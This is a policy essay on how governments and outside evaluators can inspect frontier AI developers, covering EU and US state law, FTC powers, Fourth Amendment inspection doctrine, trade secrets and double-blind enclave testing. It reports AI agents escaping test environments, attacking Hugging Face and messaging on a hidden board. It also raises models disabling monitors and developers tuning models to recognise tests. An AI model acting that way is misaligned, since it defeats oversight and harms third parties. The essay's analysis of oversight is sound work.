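The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring routine outside testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one. The second exception could matter because qualified evaluators are scarce.

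Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator and decides what access is "appropriate". A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show another way that it complies with the Act. But the Commission can ask any developer for information under Article 91, whether or not it signed. A developer without an outside evaluation may have more to explain.

### Reports to American states

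California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315, passed in 2026) have each passed a law aimed at frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a core template. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

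Illinois developers must report such incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, including models that the EU's powers may not reach. But the company writes these summaries, and officials who doubt them have no access to the models to test them.

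The developer also writes the framework, which affects how much the state can enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared two of OpenAI's published documents. The older Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties on evaluations and on testing its safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code, states only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside. California can penalise a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. By promising little about outside testing in that document, OpenAI avoided creating a duty that the state could enforce.

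OpenAI may still follow the older framework, and it has brought in more outside evaluators since May. But a law that holds a company to its own commitments gives the company a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

### A duty to hire an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires one.

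The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that each such developer will have to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. An auditor could therefore check whether a company had used its redactions to hide something embarrassing. METR has done this check by invitation for Anthropic's risk report.

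This provision requires the developer to choose and hire an auditor, who sees the internal material, but it does not give the government a right to enter. According to a guide to the law by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the state's emergency management agency receives the audit report, along with the incident reports and risk summaries. If the report seems too lenient, the agency cannot use the same provision to send an auditor of its own choosing.

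The auditor also assesses the company against its own framework. An auditor can establish whether staff followed it, but a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. Judging whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe is harder, and the audit duty does not clearly cover it.

Carahsoft's guide puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. These sums are small for companies this large, and a developer would probably worry more about the publicity of being caught without an audit.

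The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version before final passage, defines "deploy" to exclude giving a model to a third party primarily for research, development or evaluation. This should help evaluators, because a company can let an outsider test an unreleased model without triggering the duties that come with a release.

California is preparing auditors before obliging anyone to use them. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems and models. The office of the law's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The organisations will have to show the necessary expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. *California is deciding who may verify AI*,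 an article republished by the senator's office, reports that the state has to certify them by 1 January 2028.

SB 813 does not give certified organisations the right to inspect anyone, and a developer can ignore the scheme without penalty. The scheme's main value may come later, if another law, an insurer or a large customer requires an assessment and certification helps identify which assessors to trust.

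### Federal investigators

Neither CAISI nor the White House Accord can compel a developer to open its records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand evidence from an unwilling company. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, and warns that such investigations can take years.

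The FTC's usual tool is a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer questions in writing or testify. The agency cannot itself punish a company for refusing, so it has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company can argue in court that the demand is too broad or covers privileged material. If the court sides with the FTC and the company still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt.

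FTC lawyers choose what to ask for and may hire their own experts, but their questions must relate to a possible violation of the laws the agency enforces. They might compare a company's public statements about its safeguards with its internal messages, which would be a kind of audit. An FTC investigation is less suited to finding out whether a new model can deceive its monitors, unless someone has already made a public claim about that.

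State attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of them subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. The coalition sought documents about advertising, consumer data, minors, deep learning models, company policies and models' tendency to flatter users. No private evaluator at OpenAI has had nearly as broad a remit.

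### California's lawsuit

California's dispute with OpenAI shows how these demands can fail and that a state can respond by suing. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents.

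OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson told Myrow that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. No court has decided who is right. A briefing is not an inspection, and OpenAI may have briefed the office many times while producing few of the records the state wanted.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. He claims that they misled the public about the safety of their testing and that their conduct was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". The state is therefore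 suing partly because it believes there is more harm than it says it knows about.

The lawsuit gives California better tools to investigate. In discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of the suit, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath. State rules also let a party inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic records and enter its property. These powers come closer to physical inspection than anything in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. The state can have its own experts study what it obtains, and OpenAI cannot appoint them.

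A judge can order a party that resists discovery to pay the other side's costs, treat disputed facts as proven, or even rule against it. This threat should be a stronger incentive to comply than the civil penalties California is seeking from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The state may argue for a much higher count, for instance by treating each misleading statement or each person misled as a separate violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

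Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". He also thought a judge might order OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents and adopt other safeguards. Such an order could include outside checks on compliance that OpenAI would not be free to end.

Discovery has limits. The state can demand only what bears on its claims, and OpenAI can withhold privileged legal advice. A judge may keep trade secrets from the public, or from all but a few people on the state's side. A judge may also dismiss some claims early, which would narrow the evidence the state can seek. The parties may settle before much comes out, as Myrow notes. Litigation is also slow and mainly concerns what has already happened. California may spend months arguing over records of models that OpenAI has since replaced, whereas an embedded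 evaluator can look at a model during training.

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. A preservation demand makes destroying the records much riskier, but it does not let anyone read them. Evidence can also disappear by accident. Not For Private Gain recounts that agents at OpenAI had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and that when their activity crashed the service, staff rebuilt it and wiped the board in the process. This happened before the attack on Hugging Face, when nobody outside OpenAI knew the board existed.

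### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

California and Delaware have another source of leverage over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. State attorneys general supervise charities, and in 2025 OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of both states not to object to reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. They agreed not to object, subject to conditions. This was conditional access, granted so that the restructuring could go ahead.

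The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms with California. Senior members of the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed, while members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" and publish a report on that progress at least once a year.

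The memorandum gives the attorney general stronger rights over a few major decisions. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter change that weakens the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can demand any information material to his review of such a decision. He can also hire his own experts to help, and the nonprofit must reimburse the reasonable costs.

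The memorandum lets the state pick an inspector at the inspected party's expense, but only to review corporate transactions. Such an inspector would be valuable for examining AI models, but the memorandum includes no right to test a model, read agents' transcripts or visit a laboratory. Even the 21-day review might not apply to a stock market listing that left the nonprofit's control and special shares intact.

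However, OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum alone, because ending it requires both parties' written consent. A San Francisco court settles disputes. The memorandum also leaves the state free to bring other cases, so OpenAI could not use it to block the November lawsuit. Bonta's office had access to regular meetings for almost a year before it issued a subpoena about Hugging Face, which suggests that a general duty to provide information does not reliably produce the records an investigator needs.

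Delaware obtained less direct access for itself. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, will receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. She represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity".

Both states also relied on an overseer within OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safety measures and stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information regularly given to the company's directors. The nonprofit is entitled to use the company's models and research and to call on its employees. On paper, these rights give deeper access than any of the November assessors received, and the company cannot decline to renew them.

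It is hard to tell how well the committee uses these rights. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, and that further requests for information had delayed others. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier escapes from test environments before the Hugging Face breach. The committee's members serve part-time, so they may have little time to read the information they have a right to. The memorandum also does not guarantee the attorney general access to the committee's papers, so he would have to ask for them.

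### UK AISI can only ask

UK AISI is part of the British government, but Parliament has not given it any power to inspect a developer. It can ask for an unreleased model, a version with weaker safeguards, access to the chain of thought, or time to test a patch, but it cannot order a company to provide these. It also cannot enter a company's offices, question its staff or delay a release. This applies even to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

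A developer that refuses UK AISI access breaks no law. It would lose the free help of skilled testers and might have to explain the refusal in public. These consequences have been enough to secure a good deal of access, but they are smallest when the developer most wants to refuse, such as when it expects a bad result shortly before an important release.

The powers compare as follows:

| Power | Who may look | At what | Who picks the inspector | Cost of refusal |
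|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Commission staff or appointed experts | Documents, models, weights, source code | Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators | Models, with "appropriate" access | Developer | None for not signing, but the Act's duties still apply |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Independent auditor, who reports to the state | Materials needed to check compliance | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
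| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | State officials | Reports the developer writes | Neither law requires an outside inspection | Civil penalties for breaching reporting duties |
| California SB 813 | State-certified verifiers | Whatever a developer agrees to show | Participation is voluntary | None |
| FTC investigation | FTC lawyers and their experts | Documents, written answers, testimony | FTC | Court order, then contempt |
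| California's lawsuit | State lawyers and their experts | Evidence relevant to the claims | State, subject to court orders | Sanctions, including losing the case |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | Attorney general and hired experts | General information, and details of major corporate changes | Attorney general | Court action to enforce the agreement |
| UK AISI | Institute staff | Whatever a developer agrees to show | UK AISI, by agreement | No legal penalty |

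## What legal limits protect a company from forced inspection?

California's lawyers can demand OpenAI's records in discovery, but no American statute lets an official make an unannounced visit to an AI laboratory to inspect its models. If Congress passed one, a developer could challenge it under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A search occurs when the government obtains information by physically intruding on a protected area, or when it violates an expectation of privacy (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Reading a company's private records can also count as a search.

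The amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it. METR needs no warrant at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. But if an agency sent a private evaluator into a company against its wishes, a court would probably treat the evaluator as the government's agent. This could affect proposals such as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which would have the government examine developers itself and also let it direct accredited private verifiers to examine a developer over a specific concern.

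### Warrants for business premises

Without consent, US officials can force their way into the non-public parts of a business only under a warrant procedure, so that the inspector at the door does not decide alone whether the visit is reasonable. The Supreme Court established this rule in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). Seattle's fire code let the fire chief enter any commercial building as often as necessary to look for hazards. During a routine citywide check, a man refused to let an inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant, and a court convicted him and gave him a suspended $100 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

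The Supreme Court applied the warrant requirement to federal workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). An inspector had asked to see the employees' work area at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business; the agency's selection process had picked it. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant. The Court sided with Barlow, although Congress had authorised such inspections without mentioning warrants.

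The government objected that an employer could hide a hazard while the inspector got a warrant. The Court answered that the agency could get the warrant *ex parte*, from a judge who hears only the agency, and then return without notice.

An administrative warrant is much easier to get than a criminal one. Police normally have to show probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime. A regulator can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the type of industry and how often the agency wants to inspect it. According to a Justice Department brief, a federal court in Texas accepted a warrant for Mosher Steel because the agency had selected the company at random under such a plan. An AI regulator could likewise get warrants to visit every large developer on randomly chosen dates, without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing.

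Administrative inspection warrants require less evidence than criminal warrants, but they are meant for genuine regulatory inspections. Inside Privacy's *U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* reports that in 2025 a judge refused to issue one for a workplace immigration raid. An agency that used safety visits mainly to build criminal cases against a developer could be refused a warrant for the same reason.

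Much of what an inspector would want from an AI developer is in its records. In Barlow's, the government claimed that its inspectors could read any records directly related to the purpose of their visit, but the Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant for this too. The usual alternative is an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue itself. Under the Supreme Court's Seattle decision, the subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant and specific enough that complying is not unreasonably burdensome, and the company must be able to go to a judge before it is penalized. A demand for every transcript that OpenAI's agents produced in a year would invite a challenge, and the agency could more easily defend a request for the transcripts from a particular incident.

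The government also argued that Barlow had no privacy left in rooms his employees used every day. The Court replied that employees may report what they see, but a government inspector is not an employee. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has probably not opened its offices to the government by giving METR employee-level access.

### Closely regulated trades

Businesses in closely regulated trades get less protection. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court recognised that Congress has broad power to design inspections of the liquor trade, which officials had supervised since the country's early years. Two years later the Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a licensed gun dealer, who had known when he took the licence that officials would inspect his records and stock. In *Barlow's* the Court said that a business owner in such a trade "in effect consents"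 to its restrictions.

The gun dealer's consent has little in common with what Anthropic gave METR. Inspectors don't need his agreement to a particular visit, and he can withdraw his consent only by leaving the trade. But when the government suggested in *Barlow's* that every firm in interstate commerce had likewise accepted safety inspections, the Court dismissed that consent as a fiction.

The main test comes from the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles and parts he held. He had neither. They checked identification numbers against a police computer, found stolen vehicles and arrested him. State law allowed these inspections without a warrant, and the Court upheld it. A warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if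 it meets three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
- The regulation needs warrantless inspections in order to work.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells the owner to expect inspections, defines what they cover, and limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Stolen parts pass quickly through a junkyard, so the Court accepted that surprise was crucial.

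The justices disagreed about how much regulation makes a trade "closely regulated". New York required vehicle dismantlers to register, pay a fee, keep records, display their registration number and allow inspections. The majority considered this enough, partly because the city had inspected junk shops for at least 140 years. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that New York imposed similar or stricter duties on many ordinary trades, including laundries and bowling alleys. He also thought it "obvious bootstrapping" to cite the inspections themselves as proof that a trade is regulated closely enough to permit them.

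The Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) took a narrower view of the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and a hotel operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because it gave operators no "precompliance review", a chance to contest the demand in front of a neutral decision-maker before complying. Police could still issue a subpoena on the spot without suspecting a violation. An officer who reasonably feared that the hotel would alter its register could guard it until a hearing.

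The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. Each posed a clear and significant risk to the public, whereas hotels "are not intrinsically dangerous". Ordinary rules on licences, taxes and sanitation did not make hotels closely regulated. In dissent, Justice Scalia thought a quick look at a guest register was perfectly reasonable, since requiring registers would deter criminals only if hotels actually kept them.

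Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required for most government inspection programs* reads *Patel* as restricting the exception for closely regulated industries. But lower courts have not treated the decision's list of four such industries as exhaustive. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, decided after *Patel*, the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless searches of a massage business. That federal appeals court covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit sent a case about a licensed animal business in Kansas back to a lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, it also revived a claim that the state had unlawfully made the licence conditional on waiving Fourth Amendment rights. If such claims succeed, governments will find it harder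 to treat a licence as consent.

Businesses are trying to narrow the exception further. In *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, a brief to another federal appeals court, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a judge applied the exception too broadly and that a search must have a clear connection to the government's interest. States can also give companies more protection than the federal constitution does. After the Supreme Court decided *Burger*, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). A New York law allowing surprise visits to AI laboratories could therefore fail in the state's courts even if an identical federal law survived.

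### A supposed statute on AI laboratories

Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to register with an agency. The agency's inspectors could arrive at offices and data centres without notice or a warrant, read training records and agents' transcripts, and test any model, released or not. A developer that turned them away would owe $1 million a day.

No American court appears to have decided whether frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry, so both sides in a dispute would have to argue from earlier cases about junkyards and hotels. Recent legal writing about AI has focused more on other questions. For example, the Congressional Research Service's review of AI and the Fourth Amendment covers users' chatbot histories and police surveillance tools.

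The government would first argue that it has a substantial interest in preventing more attacks like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a developer would find that hard to deny. The industry's newness alone would not defeat the government's case. In *Burger*, the Court repeated its earlier warning that a test based only on how long an industry has been regulated would exempt new industries with enormous potential hazards, such as nuclear power.

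The government would also have a good argument for surprise inspections, since a company with a day's warning could delete logs, swap in a better-behaved model or train the suspect one to recognise the test. It could argue that developers have consented to inspection, because they already work under state safety laws and choose to remain in the business each time they decide to train a larger model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has criticised what it calls the Trump administration's "de facto AI model licensing system", but informal pressure would be weak evidence of consent because a company cannot look up the rules in advance.

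The developer would rely on *Patel*. Most people use AI models for harmless work, and a court might compare the models to hotels, which criminals sometimes use but which are not dangerous in themselves. The comparison is weaker for a laboratory whose own agents have attacked someone. A company that files the reports and frameworks required by present state laws does not necessarily expect officials to inspect its premises. It would also be risky for the government to cite the new statute's own inspection clause as proof that the industry is closely regulated. Justice Brennan objected to that argument as circular, and the Court in *Patel* remarked that Los Angeles had "wisely" not tried it.

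The developer's best argument is probably that the agency does not need to inspect without warrants. New York's police inspected five to ten junkyards and related businesses a day, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI agency could apply for a warrant before every visit with little effort. An *ex parte* warrant would preserve surprise. The agency could also order a company to freeze its logs until a hearing, much as police can guard a hotel register.

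I would expect the statute as written to fail for that reason, even before a judge who thought AI very dangerous. Small changes to it could alter the result:

| Feature | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to enter | A judge issues a warrant without telling the developer | The inspector decides alone |
| Companies covered | Registered developers under detailed safety rules | Any company working on AI |
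| Selection and frequency | A few visits a year under a neutral plan | Whenever an official chooses |
| Scope | Named models, logs and safety records | All files and staff messages |
| Refusal | A prompt hearing before any penalty | Immediate fines |
| Purpose | Checking compliance with safety rules | Collecting evidence for prosecutions |

A warrant would make the most difference to whether an agency could force an inspection. An agency that had one could inspect even if AI development is not closely regulated, and the court would mainly ask whether the visit followed a reasonable plan and had a definite scope. Otherwise, the agency would have to show both that the industry is closely regulated and that inspecting without a warrant is necessary.

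Congress could instead require an inspection before a developer releases a model. In *See*, the Court said it was not questioning licensing programmes that require inspections before a business operates or markets a product. An inspection requirement tied to release would not cover models a company uses only internally unless the company also needed a licence for training or internal use. A licensing law might also face other challenges, including on free speech grounds.

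Continuous monitoring would be harder to defend than visits because it is difficult to limit in time. Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026), a brief to the Supreme Court, opposes a Maine rule requiring lobster boats to carry GPS trackers around the clock. Liberty Justice Center's *Thompson v. Wilson*, filed in the same dispute, argues that even closely regulated businesses must have a chance to contest a demand before complying. Both are advocacy briefs, but a permanent government feed from a developer's servers would reveal far more than a boat's location. Hans's *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (2018) examines data demands on technology companies such as Uber and Airbnb and questions whether the inspection cases support these demands, as they first appear to.

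### Trade secrets and publication

A company that must let inspectors in may still be able to object to what they publish. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. LawAI, a legal research institute, defines a trade secret as information that a company has kept from its competitors and that gives it an advantage because it is secret. Publishing the information ends that advantage. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that patents may not have the same protection.

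Monsanto gave the government data about its pesticides in order to sell them, then sued over a law that let officials disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to keep data confidential if companies marked it as a trade secret, so breaking that promise could be a taking of property. After Congress changed the rules in 1978, Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted data, so it could not reasonably expect more secrecy than they offered. Even for the protected data, the Court would not block disclosure in advance, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

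A legislature can reduce its exposure to takings claims by setting the publication rules before developers create the information. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, also covers models released before it passed. xAI sued, and its complaint, quoted in IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". LawAI thinks the law's retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's takings claim. But Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted the required disclosures without apparent difficulty, so xAI has to explain why it cannot do the same.

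Advance notice may not be enough on its own. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court distinguished Monsanto's dangerous pesticides from ordinary produce such as raisins. The government could attach conditions to permission to sell the pesticides, but it could not treat selling raisins as a special benefit and demand property in return. A developer would argue that its models are more like raisins than pesticides. The government would have a better answer if Congress had already required a licence to release models.

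Inspectors could report most safety findings without revealing trade secrets. If they report that a model disabled its monitor in three out of a hundred tests, competitors learn little about how to build a better model, and much less than they would from details of its architecture or training. A result is not a trade secret merely because it is embarrassing, although other researchers may need some of the secret details to check it.

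Much then depends on who decides what to redact. Lawfare criticised draft AI bills that would let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, with no process for contesting the redactions. *Monsanto* does not require that much deference. A statute could have a judge or an independent official rule on disputed passages, and give the company time to appeal before publication, since publishing a secret cannot be undone.

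### Business premises in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for the home, and in *Colas Est v. France* (2002) the European Court of Human Rights held that this can cover a company's head office, branches and other business premises. French officials investigating collusion among road builders had raided 56 companies simultaneously in 1985 and taken several thousand documents. The Court accepted that a state might have more freedom to enter offices than houses, but it found a violation because the officials had very wide powers to decide the number, length and scale of their searches, and no judge had approved the searches beforehand.

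In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that inspectors do not always need a judge's prior approval. European Commission competition inspectors had visited the German railway company without a warrant. The Court found that the lack of a warrant did not by itself make the inspection unlawful, because there were other safeguards and the company could afterwards have a court fully review the inspection decision, on the facts as well as the law.

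Deutsche Bahn won its challenge to the scope of the inspections. The Commission had ordered the first inspection because it suspected unfair pricing of electricity for trains, but it had also briefed its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals, which the inspection decision did not mention. The inspectors found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to justify two further inspections. The Court annulled the decisions ordering those two inspections. Inspectors may follow up evidence of another offence that they find by chance, but the Commission cannot brief them beforehand to pursue a second subject that it has left out of the inspection decision.

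The same principle could limit evaluations under the AI Act. If the Commission obtained a model's weights to test its hacking ability, but had also privately told its experts to look for copyright violations, the developer could cite *Deutsche Bahn*. The judgment also suggests that the EU could add surprise office visits to the Act without requiring a judge's approval for each one, as long as developers could get a full review afterwards. National law might still require a judge's authorisation if a company resisted and the police had to force entry.

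The Convention also binds the United Kingdom. If Parliament gave UK AISI a right to enter Google DeepMind's offices, it would have to define that right more tightly than France did in 1985, and requiring a warrant would best protect the law from challenge.

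## Who should have to consent besides the developer?

A warrant protects a company from an arbitrary inspection, but it doesn't settle whether the company should be able to refuse a reasonable one. Developers have four main reasons for wanting to refuse. They own the models, the models embody trade secrets, a thief could steal the weights, and evaluators could carry what they learn to rivals.

### The developer's reasons

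Governments inspect many things that other people own, although an owner, such as OpenAI with its models, can normally decide who gets access. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo audits that include access to source code. They also cite EU rules on medical devices, under which outside assessors of high-risk devices often review algorithms and training data while the manufacturers keep ownership of the devices.

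Ownership is an even weaker reason for hiding material that partly belongs to other people. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that training data may contain users' private material, and that a developer may keep its datasets secret partly to protect itself from copyright claims. An author who suspects a company copied her book has no reason to respect secrecy kept for that purpose.

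Trade secrets are a better reason, and American courts can treat them as property. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned the latest methods could save a great deal of money. But evaluators can do a lot without the most valuable details. METR, for example, does its work at Anthropic without access to the model architecture.

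Cases are difficult when a secret bears directly on a risk. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that such cases lead to disputes and redactions. For example, the way a developer rewards a model in training may be both a valuable secret and the reason the model cheats. The developer can fairly insist that the evaluator read about it on a company computer and leave the details out of her report. But if the developer could withhold the material altogether, it could also withhold the explanation of the cheating.

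Apollo Research has suggested a similar compromise for raw chains of thought. According to MINT Research, which publishes digests of work on AI governance, Apollo accepts that reading them in bulk puts some intellectual property at risk. Apollo suggests that evaluators work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave them.

The weights need the most protection, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that evaluating a model remotely exposes it to theft and tampering, including by hostile states. They recommend combining technical, physical and contractual protections. In 2025 they considered evaluation on the developer's premises the best format but not yet feasible. By October 2026 METR's team had company computers and office space at Anthropic. Evaluators who work that way don't take a copy of the weights anywhere, and the added risk of theft is probably close to that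 of hiring six more researchers.

An evaluator still remembers what she learned after she leaves, but so does an employee. California law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a researcher may leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Evaluators are a bigger worry in one respect, since METR works with several competitors at once. But the four companies in METR's assessment of early 2026 knew this when they took part, and evidently thought the risk was manageable. METR stated afterwards that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. A developer may have good grounds for rejecting a particular evaluator, such as one who is about to join a rival, but those grounds don't justify rejecting all evaluators.

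### Evaluators have secrets too

The developer's secrecy is only half of the problem. Bucknall and colleagues describe it with sets. Let *P*(dev) be the information that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*(eval) the information that the evaluator requires from the developer. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

*P*(dev) ∩ *R*(eval) ≠ ∅

The evaluator also has private information, *P*(eval), and the developer has requirements, *R*(dev). If these overlap as well, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem. Information here includes assurances. For example, a developer may want to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to watch her work.

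A developer that can see an evaluator's work can spoil her test, even by accident. When she queries a model through the developer's API, she sends the developer her questions. If these end up in the training data, later models may score well because they have seen the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) interprets an analysis of 31 models as showing strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of them.

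A developer could also use what it sees to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and changed how the car's emission controls worked. An AI developer would find cheating easier than Volkswagen did, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

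Developers can promise not to keep the test questions. OpenAI says it gave outside testers of GPT-5 "zero-data retention where needed". But Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be unable to verify such a promise. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a standard set of test questions, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private questions.

There are two good objections to keeping the evaluator's methods secret. The first is that nobody else can check the quality of a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, or that evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive fields. The second is that developers know their own models best. After an early METR audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known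 more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators better access and information, even if evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew. That seems right for a test meant to check the developer's claims, though someone helping the developer fix a model has less need for secrecy.

### How a double-blind test works

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test one of its models. The testers did not see the model's weights, and the company did not see their questions. The technique relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that nobody can read, including the computer's owner. It can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so people elsewhere can check that the software is what they agreed to.

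Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares her questions and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave, for example on a rented cloud computer, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect.
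4. If their programs need to fit together closely, each can supply a mock version of its material for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material in encrypted form. Either may black out parts of its code.
6. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave confirms that the blacked-out parts use only basic operations from an approved list, such as adding numbers, none of which can send data out.
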